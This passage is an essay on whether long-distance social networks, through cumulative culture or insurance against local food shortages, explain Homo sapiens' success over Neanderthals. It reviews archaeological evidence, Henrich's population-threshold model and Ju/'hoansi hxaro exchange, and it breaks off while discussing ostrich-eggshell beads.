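# Social networks, long-distance exchange and cumulative culture in the success of Homo sapiens

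## Neanderthals, early modern humans and what a network could explain

Neanderthals were humans who lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, some thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* spread into the same lands. One explanation is that *Homo sapiens* were individually no cleverer than Neanderthals but had wider social networks, with each group tied to more groups over longer distances. On this view, those ties spread inventions and gave people somewhere to turn when food ran out at home. The idea is appealing partly because archaeologists find it increasingly hard to name anything that Neanderthals could not do. But a friendship between two camps leaves nothing in the ground, so every test of the idea is indirect.

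### The two populations and their dates

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the Neanderthals from at least about 430,000 to around 40,000 years ago. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014), a review of the archaeological record, traces their range from Portugal to the Altai mountains of central Asia, and from the bed of the North Sea to caves in Israel. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* uses mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, to argue that European Neanderthals retreated and then spread again from southwestern France after about 65,000 years ago. If so, most of the Neanderthals whom *Homo sapiens* met in Europe descended from the population that spread at that time.

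*Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, and members of the species in this period are usually called "early modern humans". Some of them lived in the eastern Mediterranean between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago and used stone tools much like those of the Neanderthals. The only human fossils found in the region from then until about 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal. If *Homo sapiens* really was absent during that time, its first expansion failed, and being *Homo sapiens* was evidently not enough to prevail.

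The later expansion lasted, and *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* puts modern humans across Eurasia by around 45,000 years ago and the end of the Neanderthals between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. The two populations therefore shared the continent for several thousand years, though perhaps not in every region, since radiocarbon dates on bone tools suggest that they did not overlap in Belgium. They also interbred. Villa and Roebroeks cite an estimate that Neanderthal DNA makes up 1.5 to 2.1% of the genomes of people outside Africa, so some Neanderthal ancestry survived after the Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct population.

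In Europe, archaeologists associate the stone tools of the Middle Paleolithic, which ended about 40,000 years ago, mainly with Neanderthals. The Upper Paleolithic followed and was mainly the work of *Homo sapiens*. It includes the Aurignacian, an early culture that began roughly 43,000 years ago, and the Gravettian, which covered much of Europe from about 34,000 to 24,000 years ago. Gravettian contacts can show what kind of network *Homo sapiens* were able to build. But because the Gravettian began some 6,000 years after the last Neanderthals, those contacts are weak evidence for the network *Homo sapiens* had while Neanderthals were still there.

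Archaeologists cannot be certain who made a set of tools from the tools alone. The Châtelperronian, a French and Spanish culture with blades and ornaments, lasted from about 45,000 to 41,000 years ago at its best-known site, Arcy-sur-Cure. Many archaeologists attribute it to Neanderthals, but they disagree about whether Neanderthals invented the ornaments, took the idea from arriving Homo sapiens, or never made them, in which case the ornaments slipped down from a later layer. If Neanderthals took the idea from Homo sapiens, information was passing between the two populations as well as within each.

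### A narrower gap in ability

The standard explanation for the Neanderthals' demise was long that *Homo sapiens* were more capable. Villa and Roebroeks collected eleven explanations, including weaker language, less innovation, poorer hunting, a narrow diet, cruder glue and smaller social networks, and checked each against the archaeological finds. They compared Neanderthals only with *Homo sapiens* who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, so that inventions made after the Neanderthals had gone would not skew the comparison. They judged that none of the explanations had adequate support.

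Neanderthals were making glue about 200,000 years ago. Two flakes of that age from Campitello in Italy carry birch-bark pitch, which does not occur in nature. The maker has to heat bark to between 340 and 400°C while keeping air away from it. Villa and Roebroeks leave open exactly how Neanderthals did this without pottery. The finding counts against the argument that Neanderthals used whatever sticky material they found, while early modern humans in South Africa mixed plant gum, beeswax and ochre to fix stone points to shafts, which takes planning.

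Some researchers still see a behavioral gap between Neanderthals and modern humans. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* recounts a 2014 *National Geographic* interview in which the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer said he had once believed the gap was major and now thought it much narrower but still there. Neanderthals could make bladelets, stone blades under four centimeters long, but these are only 5% of the tools in the relevant layers at Combe Grenal in France. Bladelets become far more common in the early Upper Paleolithic. Villa and Roebroeks conclude that the difference is one of frequency rather than competence. If few people outside the inventor's group ever saw a skill, one would expect roughly this pattern, in which it appears occasionally without becoming widespread. A lack of need for small blades would produce the same pattern.

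Specialists have mostly moved toward population-level explanations for the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, surveyed 216 researchers and found that demography was generally accepted as the main cause. But demography is a broad term, and networks are only one of the things it might cover.

### Cumulative culture, and four quantities that people confuse

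Cumulative culture is knowledge and technology that people improve over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Migliano and Vinicius point out in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that an arrow made by the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, may contain up to nine materials. Somebody had to discover how to prepare each material and join it to the others, and a young hunter today inherits the finished design. Chimpanzees also use tools and maintain local traditions, but there is so far no evidence that they have built up any tool of more than three parts in this way. Neanderthals fixed stone flakes to wooden hafts with pitch they manufactured, which looks like cumulative culture too, so the open question is how much of it they accumulated and kept.

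The collective brain is the idea that a population's inventiveness depends on how many people it connects, as well as on how able each person is. A population can hold more knowledge than any one person can. In one population of BaYaka foragers in Congo, people collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all.

The number of people in a population is distinct from the number who are linked to one another. Population size is the total number of people, density is the number per unit of area, and group size is the number who live together. Connectivity is how readily people, goods or ideas pass between groups.

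Suppose that 5,000 people live in 200 bands of 25. Records of foragers suggest that a local group of 25 to 50 has a yearly territory of about 2,500 square kilometers (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026, *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?*). If the territories do not overlap, the bands fill 500,000 square kilometers, about the area of Spain, at a density of one person per 100 square kilometers, and the centers of neighboring territories are about 50 kilometers apart. These figures do not determine how connected the bands are. A better way of fixing a spear point reaches only 25 people and is lost when their band dies out if the bands keep to themselves, but it can in time reach all 5,000 if each band exchanges visitors and marriage partners with its neighbors.

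The size of the Neanderthal population is very uncertain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* converts several genetic estimates into head counts of between 5,000 and 150,000 people across the Neanderthals' range. The uncertainty arises partly because genomes give an effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would show the observed genetic diversity. Converting this to a head count requires assumptions about who had children with whom. Small groups were not necessarily isolated. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues treat group size and isolation as separate questions, and the late Neanderthals they studied from Belgium lack the signs of close inbreeding found in earlier Neanderthals from the Altai.

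More contact does not always help invention. Simulations that Migliano and Vinicius review suggest that a large, fully connected population loses fewer skills but comes to do everything the same way, while very fragmented groups start out more varied and then lose skills one by one. Partial connectivity falls between these extremes, with links between groups loose enough for different ideas to survive.

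### The layers of forager society

Recent foragers live in nested groups, the smallest of which is the household. Several households camp together as a band. *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers* (Romano, Lozano and Fernández-López de Pablo, 2022) gives the usual size of a band as 20 to 40 people from different families. Bands belong to a wider community, whose members meet, marry and share information with each other more than with outsiders. A band cannot last indefinitely by itself. The archaeologist Martin Wobst estimated from simulations that the wider community, or maximal band, would have held 175 to 300 people in the Paleolithic under favorable conditions.

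Across the societies that Migliano and Vinicius cite, families change camps every 16 days on average, from every 6 days among the Aché of South America to every 63 among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. Many of the people they camp with are not relatives. A child therefore grows up among far more people than the 20 to 40 in camp on any given day, and a technique can reach a new camp when someone who knows it moves there.

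How far this picture fits the Paleolithic is a matter of judgment. Romano and colleagues assume that Upper Paleolithic societies were comparable to the foragers whom ethnographers have described. The assumption is bolder for Neanderthals, because nobody has ever observed a Neanderthal society. Few would doubt that they had families and bands, but the network explanation depends on the outer layer, on whether Neanderthals could count on people several territories away. A model cannot show whether they could if it bases the social structure of both populations on living foragers.

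### Four kinds of indirect evidence

Archaeologists have to work back from a pattern of objects to the encounters that produced it, which Stephen Shennan called the "inverse problem". Different histories can produce the same pattern, and an archaeological layer may mix objects from many generations. Archaeologists use four kinds of evidence as proxies for contact.

Stone provides the most plentiful evidence of how far materials moved. When archaeologists can match a tool to the outcrop it came from, they can measure the raw-material transfer, the distance between source and site. The stone moved at least that far, but the distance does not show how many people carried it. One person may have fetched it on a long seasonal round, or neighbors may have passed it along a chain of camps. Villa and Roebroeks regard the two as almost impossible to tell apart.

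Ornaments such as shells and beads are somewhat better evidence of social ties, because people don't need them to get food. The archaeologist Robert Whallon argued that when such objects travel far, they indicate ties beyond the band. It is still unclear who carried them, however, and although shell and teeth last, feathers, hide and wood mostly rot. Neanderthals used eagle claws and perhaps feathers as ornaments, so a site without beads may have belonged to people who signaled their ties in some other way.

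Style is the shared way people made and shaped things. Close similarity over a large area suggests that people learned from one another, particularly where a detail has no practical function. But two groups may also have made similar things because both descend from an earlier group, even if they have not met since, or because they independently found the same solution to the same problem. Romano and colleagues add that national and regional research traditions have strongly shaped the categories archaeologists use to sort their finds. A cultural boundary on a map may therefore partly reflect differences in how archaeologists classify what they find.

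Genomes provide evidence about mating but no direct evidence about the exchange of tools or news. Runs of homozygosity, long stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome, show that a person's parents were related, and so give some idea of how large the pool of available partners was. Samples are also small. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues screened 175 DNA libraries (batches of DNA prepared for sequencing). In at least half of them, less than 1% of the sequences matched the human genome, and the work produced only the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome.

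### Three positions

The first position is that wide networks built up technology, because more connected people invent and retain more. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which better technology then supports more people. The second position is that networks protected groups from collapse, because partners elsewhere could offer news of game, marriage partners and access to their land in a bad year. The third is that networks do not explain the difference between Neanderthals and early modern humans, either because the two populations were about equally well connected or because some other cause was sufficient.

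The narrowing gap in ability between Neanderthals and early modern humans is a bigger problem for the view that networks mattered because they improved technology than for the view that they mattered as insurance. If networks improved technology, the better-connected population should have had visibly better tools while both were alive. Insurance could have made two populations fare differently even if their tools were equally good.

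Two computer models from 2026 support the second position, with caveats. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) mapped the habitats that suited each population. The best Neanderthal areas were less well connected than those of *Homo sapiens*, and Ariane Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks "act as a safety net". However, the maps measure only whether people could have moved between good areas, not whether they had friends there.

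Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues at the University of Cantabria ran thousands of simulations for *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. Neanderthals survived in 98% of runs if *Homo sapiens* remained few, even under severe environmental change, as Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports. Neanderthal bands far from their neighbors were the most vulnerable, according to Europa Press' *La expansión del Homo sapiens y su interacción social*. *Homo sapiens* did not need better technology to displace them. Greater distance between *Homo sapiens* bands was associated with a larger population, apparently because the population was spreading out. This result fits the network view less well.

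*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* takes the third position, arguing that the internal dynamics of small populations might have been enough to cause Neanderthal extinction without competition from *Homo sapiens*. Allee effects are problems, such as difficulty finding a mate, that worsen as a population thins out. This explanation still partly depends on connectivity, because isolation increases inbreeding and makes mates harder to find.

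### Why the question comes up for AI

Romano and colleagues published their article in a journal issue on collective knowledge in animals, humans and machines. The argument about networks extends readily to machines, because a developer can run many copies of one trained model at once (each called an AI instance) and set them up to share their findings in far less time than a forager needs to walk 50 kilometers to the next camp. If links between minds explain much of human success, comparing one AI system with one person would leave out a large part of what matters. One weakness of the analogy is that instances of the same model all start with the same knowledge and habits, whereas neighboring bands had something to learn from each other because they had been doing things differently.

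## The view that larger connected populations build up more technology

People learn difficult skills by copying others, and most copies turn out worse than the original. A population therefore has to keep replacing what it loses before it can build up anything new. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that the gradual accumulation of tools suited to local conditions was crucial to the rapid spread of *Homo sapiens* across the globe. In other work, they link the pace of that accumulation to how many people can learn from one another.

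In *Demography and cultural innovation*, the archaeologist Stephen Shennan (2001) used a computer simulation to make an early version of the argument. Innovations did far better in large populations than in small ones, because useful inventions turned up more often and bad ones did less damage. Shennan argued that rapid population growth led to the appearance of a full set of modern behaviors in Africa around 50,000 years ago. Most later versions of the argument start from a different model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

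### Henrich's model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried to explain why the Tasmanians' toolkit shrank after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Other researchers dispute his account of Tasmania, but his mathematical model applies to any skill that people learn from each other.

Imagine N learners, each with some level of skill at, say, making straight arrow shafts. In every generation all of them pick out the most skilled person and try to copy that person. Two quantities describe how the copying goes:

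- α (alpha) is the typical shortfall. The most common result is a skill level α below that of the person copied.
- β (beta) is the spread. When β is large, learners draw very different lessons from watching the same expert, and some of them end up far from the typical result.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Most learners fall short of the expert, but occasionally a lucky mistake or a successful experiment puts one far enough into the tail to surpass the expert. Everybody in the next generation then copies that person instead.

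The average of the Gumbel curve lies 0.577β above its peak, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The highest of N draws lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best performer in a group of N is, on average, β ln N above the group's average.

Learners aim at that performer, so they start with an advantage of β ln N over the old average. Their results peak α below the performer, and the average result is 0.577β better than the peak. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore:

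change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term always lowers skill and the second always raises it. β measures how much people's errors differ. Greater variation helps because a few errors are improvements, which learners acquire by copying the best performer. If everyone made the same mistake, there would be nothing to choose between. N matters because a larger pool of people is more likely to include someone exceptional.

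Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel. Solving for N gives the threshold population:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The skill improves in populations larger than N* and decays in smaller ones. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher α and so need more learners. Henrich's example of a hard skill is making the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small errors in straightening the shaft or attaching the feathers ruined the arrow.

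In a group below the threshold, a reinvented skill does not last long. A gifted individual may work out the better technique again, but the people who copy it will do it slightly worse, and those who learn from them will do it worse still. Henrich points out that people could reinvent a skill many times without it ever appearing in the archaeological record.

### Three groups of 300

For a skill with α = 7 and β = 1, the threshold is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. In an isolated group of 300 learners, the skill changes by −7 + 0.577 + 5.704 = −0.72 each generation, so it decays. If three such groups link up completely, the change for the 900 learners is −7 + 0.577 + 6.802 = +0.38, so the skill improves even though each person's ability to learn is the same.

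The difference arises because larger groups more often include a learner who surpasses the expert. With these values, about one learner in 1,100 does. In a group of 300, this happens in roughly one generation in four, which is too seldom to make up for the losses in between. In a group of 900, it happens in more than half of all generations.

Changing the difficulty of the skill, with β still at 1, gives the following results.

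| Typical loss (α) | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation, 300 learners | Change per generation, 900 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +0.28 | +1.38 |
| 7 | 616 | −0.72 | +0.38 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −1.72 | −0.62 |

A small population can therefore keep improving its simple tools while losing its complex ones. Each additional learner also helps less as the population grows. Tripling the number of learners adds about 1.1 to the change per generation, whether the population grows from 300 to 900 or from 3,000 to 9,000.

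The table also shows that lowering α from 7 to 6 helps a group almost as much as tripling its size. If Neanderthals found skills slightly harder to copy than *Homo sapiens* did, the equation would predict a large technological gap even with no difference in population. Henrich assumes equal ability and shows that population alone could then produce a gap, but the equation cannot show whether ability was in fact equal. He had no measured values of α and β for any real tool, and hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment.

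### Who counts as a learner

N, the number of learners, is smaller than the population. For Tasmania, Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants. He counted only one sex, since men and women practiced different crafts, and left out children, which reduced the figure to 1,000. He then removed older people who were unlikely to take up anything new, which left 800 learners, a fifth of the population.

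N can also be much larger than the size of a group, because it counts everyone whose skill a learner can observe, wherever they live, which makes the model relevant to networks. In the earlier example of 5,000 people in bands of 25, Henrich's ratio gives each band only five learners for a given craft. With α = 7 and β = 1, a band on its own loses 4.81 units of skill per generation, while all the bands together, as one pool of 1,000 learners, gain 0.48.

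That pool is an idealization, because it requires every learner to find out who the best arrow maker is among 5,000 widely scattered people and to watch that person at work. Henrich acknowledges that letting everyone identify the best performer makes accumulation easier than it would really be.

He also tested whether the pattern depended on the Gumbel curve, and it stayed the same with a more symmetrical one. Some anthropologists think that children learn crafts mostly from their parents, so he added a version in which people copy a parent part of the time. In that version, skill rises or falls more slowly, but the threshold does not change, at least if children lose no skill on average when they copy a parent, as his equation implies.

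Henrich applied the idea to Neanderthals only briefly, in his conclusion. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, and he suggested that the technological differences might come from "group size and sociality" rather than from genes that improve thinking. He also predicted that the number of interacting learners should grow before periods of rapid technological change, which archaeologists could in principle check.

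### Many groups joined by migration

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Powell, Shennan and Thomas replaced Henrich's single pool of learners with a simulated landscape of separate groups. People learned partly from their parents and partly from other adults, the more skilled of whom attracted more learners. Some people moved between groups. Every adult began with a skill level of 10. The researchers averaged the results of 100 runs, each lasting 100 generations, and counted the skill as accumulating if the final average was above 10.

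Total population made little difference to skill once the landscape held about 50 groups. Skill rose with the density of groups, but the researchers had set migration to increase with density, so denser landscapes were also better connected.

They then divided the landscape in two. In one experiment, groups were ten times as dense in one half as in the other. Skill stayed higher in the dense half for all 100 generations, even though people could cross the boundary. In another experiment, both halves had the same density, but the typical migration range was ten times greater in one half, and skill was again higher there.

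The experiment on movement comes closest to the network explanation for the success of *Homo sapiens*, because its two populations are equally dense and equally able and differ only in their contacts. It shows that contacts alone could produce a difference in technology if their range differed tenfold, but leaves open whether *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals differed by anything like that much.

Powell and colleagues also measured how much migration reduced the number of adults a group needed to keep improving a skill. For each level of difficulty, they compared the smallest group that could do this on its own with the smallest that could do it with migrants arriving. The reduction was greatest for the most difficult skills. Newcomers widen the range of ability within a group, so learners have better examples to choose from.

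### Comparing densities in Europe and Africa

The simulations were meant to explain why Upper Paleolithic behavior appeared when it did. *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa some 160,000 to 200,000 years ago, but the full range of this behavior, including art, ornaments, bone tools and fine blades, became established in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. Many of these elements had appeared in southern Africa between roughly 90,000 and 70,000 years ago and then vanished. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, for example, people engraved abstract designs and wore shell ornaments about 75,000 years ago.

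One rival explanation is that a genetic change improved human thinking shortly before the Upper Paleolithic. Powell and colleagues object that *Homo sapiens* already lived far beyond Africa by then, so the mutation would have had to spread rapidly around the world. It would also have come too late to explain the finds at Blombos.

The researchers tested their explanation using published estimates of past population size, which geneticists had calculated from mitochondrial DNA. The estimate for Europe 45,000 years ago was an effective population of 2,905, or about 3.3 people per 10,000 square kilometers across 8.9 million square kilometers of habitable land. The researchers took that as the critical density and asked when other regions had reached it. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it about 101,000 years ago, not long before the early ornaments and engravings. The Middle East and North Africa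 reached it about 40,000 years ago, which also roughly matches the archaeology.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Estimates of the European population range from 280 to almost 16,000, so the critical density could be anywhere between 0.3 and 18 people per 10,000 square kilometers, and the dates for the other regions would shift with it. The method also assumes that Europe had only just reached the critical density 45,000 years ago. If Europe was already well above it, the other regions would have reached it earlier than calculated.

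The predicted dates fit Asia badly. The prediction for southern Asia is about 52,000 years ago, but the first archaeological signs of modern behavior there date from about 30,000 years ago. The prediction for northern and central Asia is 40,000 years ago, but the first site with the full range of these signs dates from about 22,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues suggest that the genetic method overestimated these populations because it assumes that people across a region mated at random. Alternatively, southern Asia may have had enough people but too little movement between groups.

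A different difficulty is that the advanced behaviors largely disappear in Africa between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, yet the genetic estimates show no fall in population. The researchers reply that DNA from a single part of the genome can miss a temporary crash, and that the climate worsened at about the right time. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. Its supporters can explain a populous region with few modern behaviors by a lack of contact, and the loss of those behaviors by a crash that the genetic method cannot detect.

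Powell and colleagues conclude that demography can explain when modern behavior appeared in different regions "without invoking increased cognitive capacity". Their conclusion concerns *Homo sapiens* at different times and places, and they did not estimate Neanderthal densities. They also say that their model does not explain how people first became able to invent such things. Extending the argument to Neanderthals requires assuming that they could learn and invent about as well as *Homo sapiens*.

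### Contact between groups with different tools

In Henrich's model and in that of Powell and colleagues, contact gives people better examples of a skill they already have. But a visitor may also know about something that nobody in the host group has seen. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) built a model around this second benefit in *Greater than the sum of its parts*.

The model includes three kinds of invention: rare, groundbreaking ideas called "lucky leaps", tools associated with a particular leap, and tools that combine leaps. Each leap makes between one and 11 associated tools worth having. Larger populations invent more and are less likely to lose any given tool, so the number of lucky leaps rises with the square of population size, and the number of combinations rises with its fourth power.

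Dividing a population therefore greatly reduces the technology it builds up. In one simulation, 50 people in a single population settled at about 40,000 tools, while the same number split into two isolated populations had about 8,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers made every possible combination useful in order to show how large the effect could be. They also warn that the exact relationship depends heavily on the details of the model.

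The effects of migration depended on how often it happened:

- A rare migrant set off a burst of invention, as the hosts combined the newcomer's ideas with their own. The population was still too small to keep so many tools, however, and the total gradually sank back to its old level.
- When migration was four times as frequent, new arrivals came before the gains from earlier ones had disappeared, and the number of tools stayed higher.
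- When some new combinations also increased the food supply, the population grew and could hold on to more tools. A larger population sent out more migrants, which led to more combinations and more growth.

Creanza and colleagues use this to interpret the period around the end of the Middle Paleolithic, when several new cultures, including the Châtelperronian, appeared in Europe within a fairly short time. These cultures were distinct but shared features that set them apart from earlier ones. In a simulation of three populations with occasional migration, the toolkits grew at related times and shared their core inventions while remaining partly different. When the researchers raised migration a hundredfold, the toolkits became nearly identical. They compare this to how the Aurignacian later replaced the various local cultures.

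The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers chose when migration would increase and did not fit the model to archaeological data. New people could also have brought the Aurignacian with them as they spread, replacing the local cultures without any exchange of ideas.

Archaeologists have usually seen the longer transport of stone in the Upper Paleolithic as a result of cultural change. Creanza and colleagues propose that the contacts behind it may also have been a cause of that change. They apply the same reasoning to Neanderthals, citing genetic estimates that the Neanderthal effective population was about a third that of *Homo sapiens*. If toolkits grew with population as steeply as in the model, *Homo sapiens* would have had nine times as many core inventions and 81 times as many combinations. The surviving tools from the period when both populations were alive do not differ by nearly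 that much. Either toolkits grew much less steeply with population, or most of the difference was in things that have rotted away.

### Feedback between technology and population, and a long delay

If more people produce better technology and better technology feeds more people, growth should accelerate. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) examined how quickly each effect could occur.

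Populations grow quickly compared with the pace of invention. Suppose a population begins at 1% of what the land can support and can grow by at most 1% a year. It reaches 99% of the limit in about 920 years. If an invention as useful as the bow and arrow then doubles the number of people the land can feed, the population grows to the new limit in about 460 years. Archaeologists working on the Paleolithic would hardly notice such short intervals. Over longer periods, a population is therefore nearly always close to the limit that its technology allows, and its growth depends on how quickly people improve that technology.

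In the formal model, people innovate when their income per head falls below a certain level, and the population settles into steady growth within about a thousand years. Richerson and colleagues note an important limitation: the rate of innovation in their equations does not depend on population size. They argue in words, citing Henrich as well as Powell and colleagues, that more people invent more technology and lose less of it. They expect that adding this half of the feedback to the equations would make growth accelerate.

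This reasoning fits the last 11,500 years reasonably well, since farming and population grew together. It fits the preceding ice age so poorly that Richerson and colleagues call that period "a great puzzle". Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both had large brains for perhaps 150,000 years before technology took off, and innovation during that time was slow at best. A feedback that can transform a population within a few thousand years should have done so long before, so something must have been holding it back.

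They offer several possible answers and admit that some are speculative. Lions, wolves and hyenas may have kept human numbers low by competing for the same prey. Climate swings became more violent between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, which could have favored humans, who can change their habits faster than other predators can evolve. Better weapons might also have led hunters to kill off too much of their prey, causing both their population and their toolkit to collapse. Western Eurasia may have escaped this because the far northeast of the continent was too cold for people and served as a refuge for game. They also do not rule out a late genetic change in mental ability.

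Richerson and colleagues suggest that a population may have had two stable states in the same environment. A large population with complex tools could feed itself well enough to stay large, while a small population with simple tools would stay small. A run of good conditions could lift a population from the low state to the high one, where it might stay even after conditions worsened. Two equally capable populations could therefore end up in different states through luck or location. Richerson and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals partly by reaching the high state and staying there long enough to spread.

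New forms of social organization could have helped Homo sapiens build up more technology by tying isolated groups together. Longer lives could also have helped, since older adults have had more time to learn and to teach. Richerson and colleagues cite a study of tooth wear that found 2.1 older adults for every young adult among Upper Paleolithic people, compared with 0.35 among European Neanderthals. In southwest Asia, where Homo sapiens and Neanderthals used similar stone tools, the ratio was about 1 for each. The southwest Asian sample is small, but the similarity suggests that way of life affected survival to older ages more than biology did.

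Supporters of this view disagree about what the archaeological record should show. Henrich expects the number of interacting learners to rise before a burst of technology. Richerson and colleagues expect population growth mostly to follow invention, and Creanza and colleagues leave the order open. Dating may not be precise enough to establish which came first. Richerson and colleagues consider radiocarbon dates too imprecise to link a site to a particular warm or cold phase, and after a new invention a population could grow to its new limit in less than 500 years.

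## The view that distant partners protected groups from local collapse

A wide social network could have helped *Homo sapiens* survive even if it never led to better tools. A band of 25 people lives off a limited area, and sooner or later the herds go elsewhere, a waterhole dries up or several hunters die in one winter. The band may then die out, but most of the survivors may live if they know people in a better-supplied place who will take them in. On this view, *Homo sapiens* lost fewer bands in this way than Neanderthals did, and the difference accumulated over several thousand years.

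### Hxaro in the Kalahari

The best-known arrangement of this kind is hxaro, the delayed gift exchange of the Ju/'hoansi. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied it in the early 1970s, when the Ju/'hoansi still lived mainly by foraging. In *Connecting the connected*, Wiessner explains that each band had a territory with enough food and water for an average year. But rainfall and food varied greatly between places and years, so every band could expect some years well below average.

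Hxaro partners gave each other beads, arrows, clothing and other goods. The recipient gave something back later, with no fixed date or value, and over time the gifts roughly balanced. Regular gifts mattered less for their practical use than as a sign to both partners that the relationship was in good order. That relationship committed each partner to help when the other was in need.

Wiessner asked 59 adults to list their partners and recorded 955 partnerships. The average person had 16 partners, with a range of 2 to 42, and some lived as far as 200 kilometers away. Because people may exaggerate how many partners they have, she also went through each household's possessions, asked where they had come from, and found that listed partners had given 69% of them.

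In a bad year, a Ju/‘hoansi family walked to a partner's camp and stayed as long as necessary. Censuses from 1967–68 and 1973–74 show that 93% of extended visits were to hxaro partners. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/‘hoansi Bushman networks*, explain that few villages could have fed a large party for long, so families scattered instead of moving as a band, each following the husband's or the wife's connections. Husbands and wives very rarely had partners in common, so a couple had nearly twice as many people to turn to as either spouse had alone.

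On average, people spent more than a quarter of the year on these visits, even when nothing had gone wrong. In an earlier account, Wiessner put the average time spent in partners' camps at 3.3 months a year, and Wiessner and Huang put it at 4.4 months for 1974.

Hxaro also helped people find spouses. Young adults had about 13 partners and increased this to about 24 when their first children approached marriageable age, largely by taking over partnerships from their aging parents. Some spent a year or two traveling among partners to look for a match. People also kept up ties with unhelpful partners, one person told Wiessner, "because useless people often have good children." About 45% of the average person's partnerships were inherited, so a tie could continue after the two people who formed it had died.

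Hosts could often help at little loss to themselves. A hunter who has just killed a large antelope has more meat than his family can eat before it spoils, and the surplus is worth far more to a hungry visitor than to him. Wiessner and Huang caution that hxaro may have been more structured than most foragers' gift exchange because food in the Kalahari was so unevenly distributed. Hxaro shows that foragers can maintain a safety net 200 kilometers wide, but it is weak evidence of how many foragers did so.

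### Why partners should live far away

Neighbors are easier to visit than people 200 kilometers away, but they tend to run short of food at the same time. A standard statistical formula shows how much these shared shortages matter.

Suppose that the amount of food each place yields varies from year to year with a variance of σ². A family has access to n such places and receives the average of what they yield. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two places, which is 0 if their good and bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total yield is nσ² for the places taken separately, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves:

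variance of the family's food supply = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

| Places the family can draw on (n) | Unrelated bad years (ρ = 0) | Weakly related (ρ = 0.2) | Strongly related (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.36σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 16 | 0.06σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.53σ² |

Five places reduce the variance to a fifth if their bad years are unrelated, but only to three-fifths if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more correlated places soon stops helping, because the variance can never fall below ρσ². One partner in an independent place therefore reduces a family's risk more than any number of partners whose fortunes are correlated at 0.5 with its own and with each other's. This benefit can justify walking several days to reach that partner.

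The same logic applies to outright disaster. If food fails at home one year in ten, and fails just as often but independently at a partner's camp, it fails at both in the same year about once a century. If the correlation between failures is 0.5, this happens about once every 18 years, which is less than a generation.

The formula simplifies what the Ju/'hoansi did. They moved people to the food instead of dividing the food equally, and the formula leaves out the effort of the journey. Pooling does not change the average yield, but it is worthwhile because a feast in one year cannot make up for starvation in the next.

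These networks are little use against a disaster that strikes all partners at once. Wiessner and Huang say that hxaro worked because conditions varied enough within the region. In Ice Age Europe, a cold phase that reduced game across the continent would have left partners short at the same time, pushing ρ toward 1, however far apart they lived. The insurance argument works best for local troubles, such as a herd that changes its route or a hunting party that fails to return.

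A family that runs short of food also has to know where to go. The archaeologist Robert Whallon argued that forager networks carry information about conditions in distant places. A family that walks 150 kilometers to a camp that is just as short of food is worse off than if it had stayed home. Regular visits and passing travelers bring news that reduces this risk, so a network can be valuable even when its members have no food to spare, if they know who does.

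### Evidence from ostrich-eggshell beads

Hxaro was observed in the twentieth century, and archaeologists want to know whether foragers did anything similar in the distant past. Ostrich-eggshell beads are a sensible thing to study because they were a favorite hxaro gift and they survive in the ground.

Stewart, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Ostrich eggshell bead strontium isotopes reveal persistent macroscale social networking*, traced beads from highland Lesotho to their sources. Strontium passes from rock and soil into plants, then into the ostriches that eat the plants, and finally into their eggshells. The ratio of strontium isotopes varies with local geology, so the ratio in a bead reflects the area where the ostrich fed. The team mapped these ratios across the region using plants, soil and the teeth of small mammals, then compared them with the ratios in 27 beads from two rock-shelters,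 Sehonghong and Melikane.

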